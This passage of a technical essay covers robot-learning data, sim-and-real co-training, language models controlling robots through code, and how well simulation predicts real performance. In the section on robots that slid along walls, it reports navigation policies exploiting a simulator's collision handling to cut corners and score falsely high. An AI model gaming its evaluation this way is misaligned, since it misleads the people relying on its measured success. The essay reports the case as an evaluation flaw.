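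The most relevant robot data was about 400 hours of recordings of two-armed wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home. The rest came from arms fixed in place in other homes and from various laboratory robots. *MolmoB0T* puts the model's real-robot data at more than 10,000 hours, so those 400 hours made up less than 4% of it.

### What an instruction leaves open

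The instruction "Put the mug on the shelf" selects one of a trained policy's many behaviors. It doesn't specify that the mug should stand upright or that the other cups should stay where they are. If the robot does these things anyway, it is because the people who recorded the demonstrations did them. Language instructions therefore leave much of the goal to be specified by the demonstrations, which saves people from writing it out but makes it hard to check.

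A policy also learns to follow instructions only if they help it predict the robot's actions in the training data. Suppose every recording made in a certain kitchen shows a mug going onto a shelf. The policy can then predict the actions from the images alone, and it may put the mug on the shelf even when asked to put it in the sink. To prevent this, people have to record different tasks from similar starting scenes.

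Selecting training data and evaluating robots also require a test of success that the instruction doesn't provide. For the last phase of training, Physical Intelligence kept only recordings that were successful and not too long, a selection it could not have made from the instruction alone. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a robot close a cabinet door and counted it as closed if it was less than 5 degrees open. The instruction "close the door" doesn't include that threshold, which would be wrong for a cupboard with a latch.

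When the model moves on from "pick up the plate" to the next step, it is in effect predicting from camera images that the plate is in the gripper. Nothing corrects this learned prediction if it is wrong. Physical Intelligence's later method, RECAP, still needed people to label whole attempts as successes or failures.

### Results in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Physical Intelligence tested $\pi_{0.5}$ in homes that were not in its training data, where it did jobs with many stages, such as putting all the dishes in the sink or picking clothes up off a bedroom floor. The company believes this was the first time an end-to-end learned system had done such long and dexterous work in entirely new homes. Earlier systems of this kind had mostly managed tasks that took less than a minute.

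$\pi_{0.5}$ looks less capable in the *MolmoB0T* team's test, which shows that a policy with thousands of hours of real experience can still fail because someone moved the camera. The tasks were short, so the test doesn't measure how well $\pi_{0.5}$ tidies a bedroom.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence's successor to its earlier models, and claim "emergent capabilities" for it in their title. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a work on the reliability of such systems, cites Google DeepMind's July 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, in which the company promises "whole-body intelligence". Independent tests in unfamiliar homes would be better evidence of what these models can do than either claim.

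The most reliable results come from narrower work. Ambi Robotics runs machines that sort parcels in warehouses and postal facilities, where the parcels vary but the task and surroundings hardly change. The machines work without supervision but drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Over four years, they sorted more than 100 million parcels and produced 22 years of robot data, according to the company's co-founder Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley. If those are years of continuous operation, a machine handles a parcel about every seven seconds, so it drops fewer than one in a hundred.

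### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, another Berkeley roboticist and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real-robot data limit what a model can learn. The substitutes include simulation, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that people use to record movements without a robot. Readers restate and dispute his reasoning in the comments under Levine's essay, and he discussed simulation at length on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. Together, these give roughly the following argument:

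1. Substitute data helps only where it overlaps with what the real robot will do.
2. A more capable model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so the useful overlap shrinks as models improve.
3. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but hiding them weakens it.
4. Practice in a simulator brings no new information about the world.
5. So substitute data can supplement real data but can't replace it.

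The first premise is sound, but the overlap depends on the task. It was tiny for the force-sensing policy that wiped a whiteboard reliably after training on real demonstrations but almost never after training on simulated ones. *MolmoB0T*'s policy trained only on simulated recordings, so the overlap there was evidently large. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) similarly calls simulation the cheapest robot data to scale up, but says that imperfect simulators can't fully reproduce the physics of contact and materials.

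The second premise looks doubtful, partly because of evidence from Levine's own company, Physical Intelligence. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports the company's finding that its models began to benefit from recordings of people as their robot data became more diverse. If better models simply learned to keep the two kinds of data apart, the benefit should have shrunk. Levine made a similar point on the podcast, saying that large models trained on real data get much better at using all other data, just as language models now learn from synthetic text. A model can apparently recognise a simulated kitchen as simulated and still learn something from it that works in a real one.

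Levine was asked why pilots can learn in simulators if robots can't. He answered that a pilot in a simulator wants to learn to fly the aircraft, whereas a model trained on both simulated and real data learns the simulator as one more task. This describes ordinary imitation learning well, but it depends on the training objective, which engineers can change. For example, they can choose simulated datasets by how well the resulting policy performs on a real robot. Levine replies that any such method still depends on being able to train for the real task.

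Evidence from narrow tasks counts against the third premise. The navigation policy with a frozen image encoder and the drone that received only an estimate of its position both did well, although both designs hid the quirks of simulated images from the policy. A general household robot can discard less information, since almost any detail might matter for some instruction. One of Levine's readers suggests training a vision-language-action model on more and more synthetic data to see whether its performance drops.

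The fourth premise is true but proves less than it seems to. A simulator contains the laws of motion and the robot's measured dimensions, which the robot would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. Levine accepts that a simulator lets a robot rehearse and compare alternatives. But it can't supply facts that nobody has measured or modelled, such as how a wet mug slides on a particular shelf liner.

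The conclusion fits recordings of people better than it fits simulation. According to the survey of robot hands, one system had almost no success without robot data, and about two human demonstrations were worth one robot demonstration. Another did worse with five human recordings per robot recording than with two. Unlike a recording of a human hand, a simulated recording at least contains commands for the right robot. *MolmoB0T*'s results show that moving rigid objects doesn't require real-robot demonstrations, although its network had already learned from real images.

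Several readers objected that the essay's main point is obvious, since it is always best to train on the real thing. One answered Levine's tennis comparison by saying that players develop most of their skill in drills, and that the useful question is how much of the real thing a robot needs. Another noted that data from a two-fingered gripper is a poor substitute for data from a humanoid's hand, perhaps poorer than data from people. By that standard, most of the data behind $\pi_{0.5}$ is also substitute data, because it came from robots other than the ones that cleaned the homes.

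### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Even if real data is the best kind, there may be far too little of it. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, argues that this shortage will delay general-purpose robots longer than many people expect. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang are among those who expect robot butlers and surgeons within a few years.

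A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot time, which many robots working at once collected in less than a calendar year. At that rate, he writes, a robot trained on a comparable amount of data would be ready in 100,000 years. A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, gives a similar estimate of about 70,000 robot-years, based on a comparison with the training data of the language model Llama 2.

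The estimate assumes that data collection continues at the same speed, but it has sped up. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 whose title includes "over 100K hours of real-world trajectories". That is more than 11 years of data, about ten times Goldberg's figure, although it is unclear from the title whether robots recorded all of it.

More money could speed up data collection further, making 100,000 years of data feasible to gather, though very expensive. That is 876 million hours, which 100,000 operators could record in a little over four years if each recorded 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed wage of \$20 an hour, they would cost about \$17.5 billion. The robots would cost much less. Levine says the arms at Physical Intelligence cost about \$3,000 each, compared with \$30,000 for those he bought when he started his laboratory, so 100,000 pairs would cost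 \$600 million. These estimates are optimistic because operators also spend time on resets and repairs.

Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, measured in human hours. This overstates the need in one respect, because a vision-language-action model is built on a model already trained on web data, so it doesn't have to learn from robots what a mug is. But it also understates the need, because each image in a robot video is nearly the same as the one before, so an hour of video contains less variety than an hour of reading. Nobody knows which error is larger.

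The number of hours is a poor measure of how useful training data is. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but the video doesn't include motor commands, and Goldberg considers it extremely difficult to recover precise finger movements from it. In a comparison described in the survey of robot hands, 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves were more useful than two million hours of web video. Ambi has 22 years of parcel-sorting data, compared with Xiaomi's 11 years, but nobody would expect a robot to learn to cook from Ambi's data.

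Goldberg doesn't deny that data will eventually be enough, but he advises combining learning with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to earn money and collect data while they work. This addresses the "chicken-and-egg problem" that Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described to Understanding AI: robots need data to do useful work, but they need to do useful work to collect much data. The approach is convincing for sorting parcels. It is less clear how a company would move from there to kitchens, because the engineering that makes sorting reliable depends on the surroundings staying the same.

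Goldberg is now too pessimistic about simulating manipulation. He calls it "notoriously unreliable" because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. That is still a fair warning about difficult contact, but policies trained in simulation have since inserted real pegs and put objects into containers in unfamiliar rooms.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Co-training uses both sources in one training run. Maddukuri and colleagues write the loss as

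$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}},$$

where each term is the ordinary imitation loss on one dataset and $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated one. They tested this on a robot arm in a kitchen, with 50 real demonstrations per task, and on a humanoid at a table, with 20.

The simulated data came from two sources. One was an existing collection of kitchen and tabletop scenes, made without the real tasks in mind. The other was a set of "digital cousins", which are simulations with the same robot, goal and types of object and furniture as the real task, but not exact copies. MimicGen and its successor for two-handed robots turned a few dozen human demonstrations into thousands of recordings.

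| Task | Real attempts per test | Real data only | Real and existing simulation | Real and digital cousins | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: object into sink | 36 | 44% | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Arm: object into cabinet | 32 | 38% | 53% | 72% | 72% |
| Arm: close cabinet door | 10 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: move cup | 20 | 65% | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Humanoid: milk onto shelf | 10 | 50% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
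| Humanoid: pour out a ball | 10 | 65% | 70% | 85% | 90% |

Average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with all three sources. Without the door task, the gain is 27 points instead of 38. The absolute rates are also a little high, because Maddukuri and colleagues tested each policy at three points in training and reported the best result. With ten attempts per test, a policy with a true success rate of 60% would score about 73% on average this way. The humanoid also got half credit for picking an object up without finishing the task. But the same scoring rules applied to every training mix, and simulated data helped on every task.

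Simulation also helped where the real demonstrations had gaps. The humanoid's success rate rose from 10% to 80% when it had to move cups and other objects that it had not handled in the real demonstrations. The arm's success rate rose only from 11% to 28% when the objects stood in a part of the counter that the real demonstrations had left out. In another experiment, adding 4,000 simulated demonstrations still helped after the number of real demonstrations increased from 40 to 400.

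The mixing ratio matters a good deal. For the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success was highest, at 95%, when $\alpha$ was 0.99, meaning that 99% of training samples came from simulation. Because 98% of the demonstrations were simulated, each real one still came up about half as often as each simulated one. An even split, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, did worse; it showed the network each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one. At 0.999, each real demonstration came up only a twentieth as often as each simulated one, and success fell to 60%, slightly below the 65% reached without any simulation.

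That drop is the best support in these experiments for Levine's conclusion. The simulated data was the same throughout, but most of its benefit disappeared when the network rarely trained on the real recordings. The other results count against treating substitutes for real data as a distraction, since 20 real demonstrations were much more useful with simulation than without it. The shortage of real data that Goldberg estimates also matters less if a robot needs 20 demonstrations of a task instead of several hundred.

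The experiments don't settle what happens with very capable models, the subject of Levine's second premise, because Maddukuri and colleagues trained fairly small policies, mostly on picking things up and putting them down. Larger models are already trained on mixed data. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) was trained on data from real robots, human videos and synthetic data. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports that policies with broad training on simulated and real data needed only a fraction of the usual data to learn a new task. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same loss as Maddukuri and colleagues and sets $\alpha$ just below 1, so the policy learns almost entirely from simulation, supplemented by a small amount of real data.

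Matching the simulation to the real task still takes work. Leaving the simulated camera at its default position cut success on the cup task from 95% to 70%, though roughly matching the real camera's position was enough. Liquids and soft objects remain hard to simulate. A digital cousin also needs the same success check as the real task, so someone still has to define success for each one, such as how far open a door can be and still count as closed.

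## General-purpose models that control robots through code

Engineers can also connect a robot to a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, that wasn't trained as a robot policy. The model receives the instruction, camera images, a description of the robot, and a list of functions it can call, such as one that moves the gripper to a given point. It either calls these functions one at a time or writes a short program that combines them. The model's weights don't change, and engineers don't have to record hours of demonstrations first.

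The idea goes back to *Code as Policies* (2022), in which a language model wrote robot-control programs. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such early systems often relied on hand-tuned functions, including one that stacked a list of objects in order. If a function does most of the task, success is weak evidence of the model's own ability.

### One cycle with the mug

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Real*, describe an interface with 18 functions. With these, a model could put a mug on a low, open shelf as follows:

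1. The program requests colour and depth images from an overhead camera.
2. The model finds the mug in the image and draws a box around it. One function traces the mug's outline, and another returns the centre, height and orientation of the visible part.
3. The model chooses where the fingers should grip and in which direction they should close. A function converts this choice into gripper poses.
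4. The program moves the arm through these poses, closes the gripper and lifts it slightly.
5. The model checks a new image to see whether the mug has come up too. If it hasn't, the model writes another attempt.
6. The model picks a pixel on the shelf. The program calculates the release pose, puts the mug down and takes another image, from which the model judges whether the task is done.

None of the 18 functions returns an object's exact position or a verdict on the task, even in simulation. But they hide a good deal of work, starting with calibration. If a pixel $(u,v)$ shows something at depth $Z$, its position relative to the robot is

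$$p = R\,Z\begin{pmatrix}(u-c_x)/f\\(v-c_y)/f\\1\end{pmatrix} + t.$$

Here $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, and $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the image. The rotation $R$ and the offset $t$ describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot, and engineers usually measure them in advance. If $R$ is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of a mug 60 cm from the camera is off by about 1 cm.

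Inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given pose, is also hidden, and so are the collision checks that reject arm positions where an elbow would hit the shelf.

Fu and colleagues measured how much such functions help. They gave 12 models seven simulated tasks and replaced convenient functions step by step with more basic ones. The average success rate fell at each step, including the step from exact object positions to estimates from images. Seven of the researchers used the same basic functions to write programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched this rate on its first try, though the researchers had been able to debug their programs.

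The models could make up much of the difference themselves. One system could retry, received written descriptions of what had changed in the images, and reused helper functions from earlier successful programs. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The tested models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison still shows how much of a robot's apparent skill can come from the functions.

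### GPT-6 Astra and the elevator button

In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the model more basic controls. Their robot has two arms, wheels and three cameras, and Astra could only set joint angles, drive the base, and request images and joint readings. The task was to approach an elevator and press the call button, first in a simulated lobby and then in a different, real lobby.

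They varied what else Astra received. Some trials came with files describing the robot's body, and others with material from one successful simulated attempt.

| Extra material | Mean time, simulation | Mean time, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 s | 740 s |
| Description of the body in words | 1,160 s | not tested |
| Mechanical files | 580 s | not tested |
| Mechanical files and camera geometry | 437 s | 348 s |
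| Written summary of the attempt | 878 s | not tested |
| Summary and images | 851 s | not tested |
| Summary, images, commands and joint readings | 321 s | 371 s |
| All of the above | 289 s | not tested |

The time includes reading the material, waiting for the model, writing code, moving and confirming the result. It excludes calibration and returning the robot to its starting position.

Astra succeeded in every trial, but each mean comes from only three trials. On the real robot, every trial with body files or the full simulated record was faster than the fastest trial without either. If the extra material made no difference, three trials would all be faster than three others by chance one time in 20. The material probably does speed Astra up, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the three real-robot trials without it took from 432 to 980 seconds.

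With the body files, Astra wrote its own code to calculate where given joint angles would put the gripper. With the full record, it could reuse an arm pose that had already worked instead of searching for one. When the simulated robot started 10 to 100 cm from the original place, Astra was faster with the record in all nine paired comparisons, by about 60% on average. On the real robot, the record sometimes misled Astra, which twice set off to the left and had to correct to the right.

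The simulated and real lobbies also had different criteria for success. In simulation, the button turned red and the simulator recorded the press. The real button was stiff and its light was unreliable, so a person watched and reported success when the gripper touched the button, although Astra's instructions required the button to go down. The real trials are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can reach a button than that it can press one or tell when it has.

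### Skills learned in simulation and kept as text

In *Skill2Real*, the model practises in simulation and keeps written skills. Each skill combines advice in words, a code template and a short description of what to keep track of. Three copies of the model share the work:

- The Proposer attempts tasks using only what the 18 functions return, and suggests new skills.
- The Verifier reads the simulator's state to find out what went wrong, then explains it without hidden coordinates or other facts that the Proposer couldn't have obtained.
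- The Governor accepts a skill only if further simulated attempts support it.

The model first learns local skills, such as gripping a bowl by its rim, and then task skills, such as the order for stacking things. GPT-5.6 Sol built the library of these skills on 90 simulated household tasks. GPT-6 Astra then used the unchanged library to control a real UR5e arm. Astra had no Verifier or Governor, so unlike the coached models in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, it had no help from the simulator's state during the test.

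| Method, 20 real attempts per task | Pick and place | Sorting | Arranging number cubes | Drawer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues' system | 15% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Astra, no learned skills | 40% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 28% |
| Astra, task skills only | 50% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 38% |
| Astra, local skills only | 80% | 80% | 65% | 0% | 56% |
| Astra, both | 95% | 85% | 85% | 50% | 79% |

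Astra without learned skills is the best baseline because it uses the same model, functions and robot. The rise from 28% to 79% is far too large to be due to chance, and it required no real demonstrations. The drawer result is less certain because it is based on 10 successes in 20 attempts.

In simulation, leaving out the Verifier during training lowered success on unfamiliar tasks from 56% to 39%. The drop may overstate the value of giving the Verifier the simulator's state, because *Skill2Real* didn't test a Verifier that sees only images. On the same unfamiliar tasks, the finished system succeeded 76% of the time when the instruction had changed but only 36.5% when objects had moved. It seems to interpret new requests more easily than it adjusts its movements.

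### Good decisions and poor contact

Other tests in 2026 found the same weakness. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models in simulation. Three scored above 95% on following instructions, but all four scored 39% to 47% on general manipulation. The trained robot policies listed for comparison scored 63% to 66% on manipulation. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) also reports good task-level decisions but poor handling of physical contact.

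*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) is more favourable to frontier models, finding that they recover from failed movements and do much better than robot policies not adapted to the test. These results are compatible with the less favourable ones, because unadapted policies are a much weaker baseline than adapted ones.

The models' success may also depend on the form of the commands. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), success was only 20% when the model had to set joint angles directly. The paper infers that the models' ability doesn't come mainly from learned robot movements, which would explain why functions that handle the geometry help so much.

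*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real robot arms, with six tasks and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best average score was 48%, mostly from partial progress. A typical difficulty was that the gripper's reading was the same whether it held the rim of a thin-walled bowl or nothing, so the only reliable check was to lift. Stronger models did this consistently, while weaker ones often let go of bowls they had already gripped. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own, so the scores also depend on how well it reads images.

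Leet and colleagues report the most clearly negative result, which came from another team. In simulation, Astra outperformed all 40 published robot policies on the RoboDojo benchmark. When the team tested Astra on real arms, they stopped after 33 trials because it had repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the hardware.

### Waiting time and cost

In experiments by He, Xie and colleagues, 15 to 25 seconds passed between successive calls to the model. In one slow simulated trial that began close to the button, the robot spent about 10 seconds moving and 130 seconds waiting between movements. A mug that slips from a gripper 20 cm above a table lands in 0.2 seconds, so any reaction to a slip has to come from code that runs without waiting for the model.

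Astra once wrote such code unprompted. Its program moved the robot forward briefly, checked the image for red pixels, and repeated this until the button lit up. The researchers turned it into a reusable function and tested it near the simulated button, with nine trials per condition. The function cut the mean time from 169 to 118 seconds. A version that made only one short movement per call took 120 seconds, so the automatic repetition contributed little to the saving. The stopping rule would also have been of little use in the real lobby, where the button's light was unreliable.

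Leet and colleagues measured the cost per subtask, such as getting one more object into a safe, including the cost of failed attempts. The hourly figures below are this cost multiplied by the number of subtasks completed per hour.

| Model and setting | Time per subtask | Cost per subtask | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 min | \$4.51 | about \$245 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 1.7 min | \$1.22 | about \$43 |
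| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 min | \$0.38 | about \$5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 min | \$0.97 | about \$7 |

Two of these models already cost less than a teleoperator at the \$20 an hour assumed earlier, but they are far slower. Long delays can also harm the robot. Argon sometimes spent so long reasoning with an arm stretched out that a joint overheated.

The lowest cost per subtask fell by a factor of 6.2 between models released in July and September 2026, and the highest speed rose by a factor of 4.4. Cost therefore looks like a temporary obstacle. Latency is a more serious obstacle, because cutting it tenfold, from 15 seconds to 1.5, would still leave a robot too slow to catch a slipping mug.

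### Does code remove the interface problem?

Using general-purpose models to control robots through code mostly shifts the sensing and goal-specification problem rather than solving it. A person can state the goal in words, and the model can decide from images whether it has finished, so nobody has to write a reward function or success test to run the robot. But the model can be wrong about whether it has finished, and the elevator study still relied on a person to judge this. Engineers also have to supply perception functions, calibrate cameras and joints, and limit dangerous movements.

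Reading images is another weak point, though much more for some models than others. When Huang and colleagues degraded the simulated camera images with noise, lost frames and a partly covered lens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 96% to 18%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 97% to 76%.

Moving the problem still helps, because much of the remaining work is done once per robot instead of once per task. The same 18 functions served all four tasks on the UR5e. This weakens the claim that every new task needs its own engineering, at least for tasks that the functions can express. Kneading dough, for example, needs more than a function that moves a gripper to a pose.

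Stronger models are also taking over some of the engineers' work. Astra calculated arm positions from the robot's files, and the better models in Leet and colleagues' tests detected that the arm sagged and compensated for it.

In a decisive experiment, a model would have to calibrate and control an unfamiliar robot using only joint commands, camera images and the manufacturer's documentation. If it then did household tasks about as well as it does with engineers' functions, and independent observers agreed with its claims of success, the interface problem would be largely solved for those tasks. If newer models kept improving with prepared functions but still failed without them, or after someone nudged a camera, they would still be relying on engineers to solve the interface problem when writing those functions.

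## Whether success in simulation predicts success on a robot

Researchers also use simulators to test policies, including ones that learned entirely from real data. A simulation can rank two policies correctly but give badly wrong estimates of their success rates and risks. Suppose two policies for putting mugs on shelves score 90% and 80% in a simulated kitchen. The first may also be the better one in a real kitchen, but succeed there much less than 90% of the time or be unsafe to run near people.

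### Why real tests are so expensive

If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and it makes $N$ independent attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 real attempts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 5,000 attempts and the same success rate, the standard error is 0.7 points. Comparing two policies takes more attempts than measuring one to the same precision, because both measured rates have sampling error. When success rates are near 50%, each policy needs about 200 attempts for a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error.

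Eric Jang changed his mind about simulation because of this arithmetic. By 2021, he had spent three years on a robot project that deliberately avoided it. The project succeeded, but the resulting robot half worked on a great many tasks, and it was hard to tell whether a change had made it better. Detecting a one-point improvement takes thousands of attempts across different tasks, rooms and lighting, and a person has to reset the scene after each one. A few attempts can reveal only large improvements, such as from not working to sometimes working.

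Jang considered two easier ways to test on real robots. A team could test a cooking robot only on banana bread, but it would miss a change that improves the bread and ruins the robot's stir-fry. It could also let a new policy propose actions while another policy controls the robot, but it would not learn whether those actions would have worked. He concluded that anyone who studies general-purpose robots now needs simulation or some other offline test, preferably several combined.

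Running more simulated attempts reduces only random error. 5,000 attempts can give a very precise estimate of the simulated success rate, but the success rate on a real robot may still be 40 percentage points lower.

### What a correlation can and can't reveal

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by whether better simulated scores go with better real ones, even if its graphics and physics are imperfect. They test $n$ policies in both settings and calculate the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the robot, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, it is

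$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Suppose three policies score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 50, 40 and 30 on the robot. Each set of scores differs from its average by 10, 0 and −10. The top of the fraction is $100 + 0 + 100 = 200$ and the bottom is $\sqrt{200}\times\sqrt{200} = 200$, so $r = 1$. The correlation is perfect even though every policy scores 40 points lower on the robot. It would also be 1 if the robot scores were 51, 50 and 49, but then choosing the best policy would hardly matter.

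Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that $r$ can also change drastically because of small random differences when the policies are about equally good. They add a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For any two policies $i$ and $j$, let $v_{ij}$ be the difference between their real scores if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 if it puts them in the right order. The measure is

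$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\, v_{ij}.$$

Each policy thus contributes its worst misranking. If the real scores are 50%, 48% and 20%, a simulator that swaps the top two gets a violation of 0.013, while one that swaps the bottom two gets 0.187. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same for both, although the first swap reverses two nearly equal policies and the second puts a 20% policy ahead of a 48% one.

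### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot that had to drive to given coordinates in a 6.5 by 10 metre room. They scanned the room with cardboard boxes placed in three different arrangements, loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator, and ran the same journeys in the simulator and the real room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

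With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between the two was only 0.18. Much of the mismatch came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. The policies had learned to use the sliding to cut corners, and the simulator then measured the path as a straight line, even where the line passed through the wall.

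Kadian and colleagues tried different settings for sliding and for random errors in the robot's movement. Switching both off worked best and raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

The new correlations are probably slightly too high, because the settings were chosen to best match the real results of the same nine policies. There is a good physical reason to switch off sliding, but real robots do make movement errors, so the better match without simulated errors suggests that those errors were unrealistic.

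Sliding also seems to have hurt the simulator's reliability as a test more than it hurt the policies trained with it. The three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real path score, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although the groups also differed in how much movement error they were trained with.

### Testing robot arms in simulation

Navigation policies mostly leave their surroundings unchanged, but a robot arm changes the scene whenever it touches something. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a test suite that runs policies trained on real data in simulated versions of two common laboratory setups. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements of the real one, placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched colours and textures to the real ones.

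Across six policies and three types of task on one of the robots, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.924 and the rank violation averaged 0.056. Comparing a policy's commands with recorded ones, which needs no simulator, gave a correlation of only 0.308. But three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, one of them very early, and such a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

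More impressively, Li and colleagues used simulation to make a prediction that they then tested on a real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base failed every time with one colouring of the arm and succeeded 29.3% of the time with another, while a policy called RT-1-X was less sensitive to the colouring. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

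SIMPLER is less suitable for newer policies because most of them use a camera on a moving wrist, and SIMPLER can't simulate that camera's view. Hickok also cites *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tested five policies with three simulators and 1,115 real attempts. SIMPLER's ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with their ranking in the real attempts. A high correlation may therefore not hold for new policies or a new setup.

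*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves the camera problem by reconstructing the whole scene in 3D from a few minutes of video, which usually takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time. It compares four vision-language-action models in six scenes, with 20 real attempts per model in each scene. The correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was never below 0.81. With only four models, unrelated scores would reach 0.9 by chance about one time in 20, so a single scene would prove little. Six scenes are much better evidence, though they all involved the same four models.

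Before the simulated test, Jain and colleagues had to fine-tune each model briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real-robot results was too low to rank the models, and too much fine-tuning lowered it again. The model tested in simulation therefore differs slightly from the one trained on real data.

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, avoided this fine-tuning. They fitted the simulated arm's friction and motor inertia to real recordings, then tested three models on seven tasks in nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real attempts, varying what the robot saw and how it had to move. The simulated scores were close to the real ones and strongly correlated with them.

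However, combining several tasks in one correlation can hide a wrong ranking. Suppose policy A scores 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one in simulation, and policy B scores 80% and 10%. On the real robot, they swap scores. Over the four pairs of scores, $r$ is 0.96, although the simulation ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks. The correlation is high only because both policies score much higher on the easy task than on the hard one, in simulation and on the robot. Sedlacek and colleagues guard against this by also reporting rank violations, which were low, but with only three models there are few chances for a wrong ranking.

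### A correct ranking with inflated scores

Hickok tested the opposite direction, with policies that had never trained on real data from his setup. He ran four learned policies and an agent that combines one of them with a language model, using 45 arrangements of objects in a simulator and on a real low-cost arm.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 points |
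| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 points |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 points |

The simulator ranked all five correctly, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. Some luck was still involved, because $\pi_{0.5}$ had only one more success than MolmoAct2 on the real arm.

The success rates are much less reliable. Every one was higher in simulation than on the real arm, and the gaps varied too much to correct by subtracting a fixed number. GR00T led MolmoAct2 by 31 points in simulation but by 9 on the real arm. Hickok traces part of the problem to a plastic bin that was much lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the real arm easily knocked it out of place. He had also made many of the larger objects smaller in the simulator. Both errors could be fixed, but he found them by running the real tests that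 a simulator is supposed to replace.

### Benchmarks that match no real setup

Each of these simulators imitates a particular robot and its surroundings. General benchmarks predict real performance much less well. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image encoders for robots and found a correlation of −0.475 between a general benchmark and real performance, so encoders that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on real robots. The correlation was 0.895 for simulated tasks designed to match the real ones.

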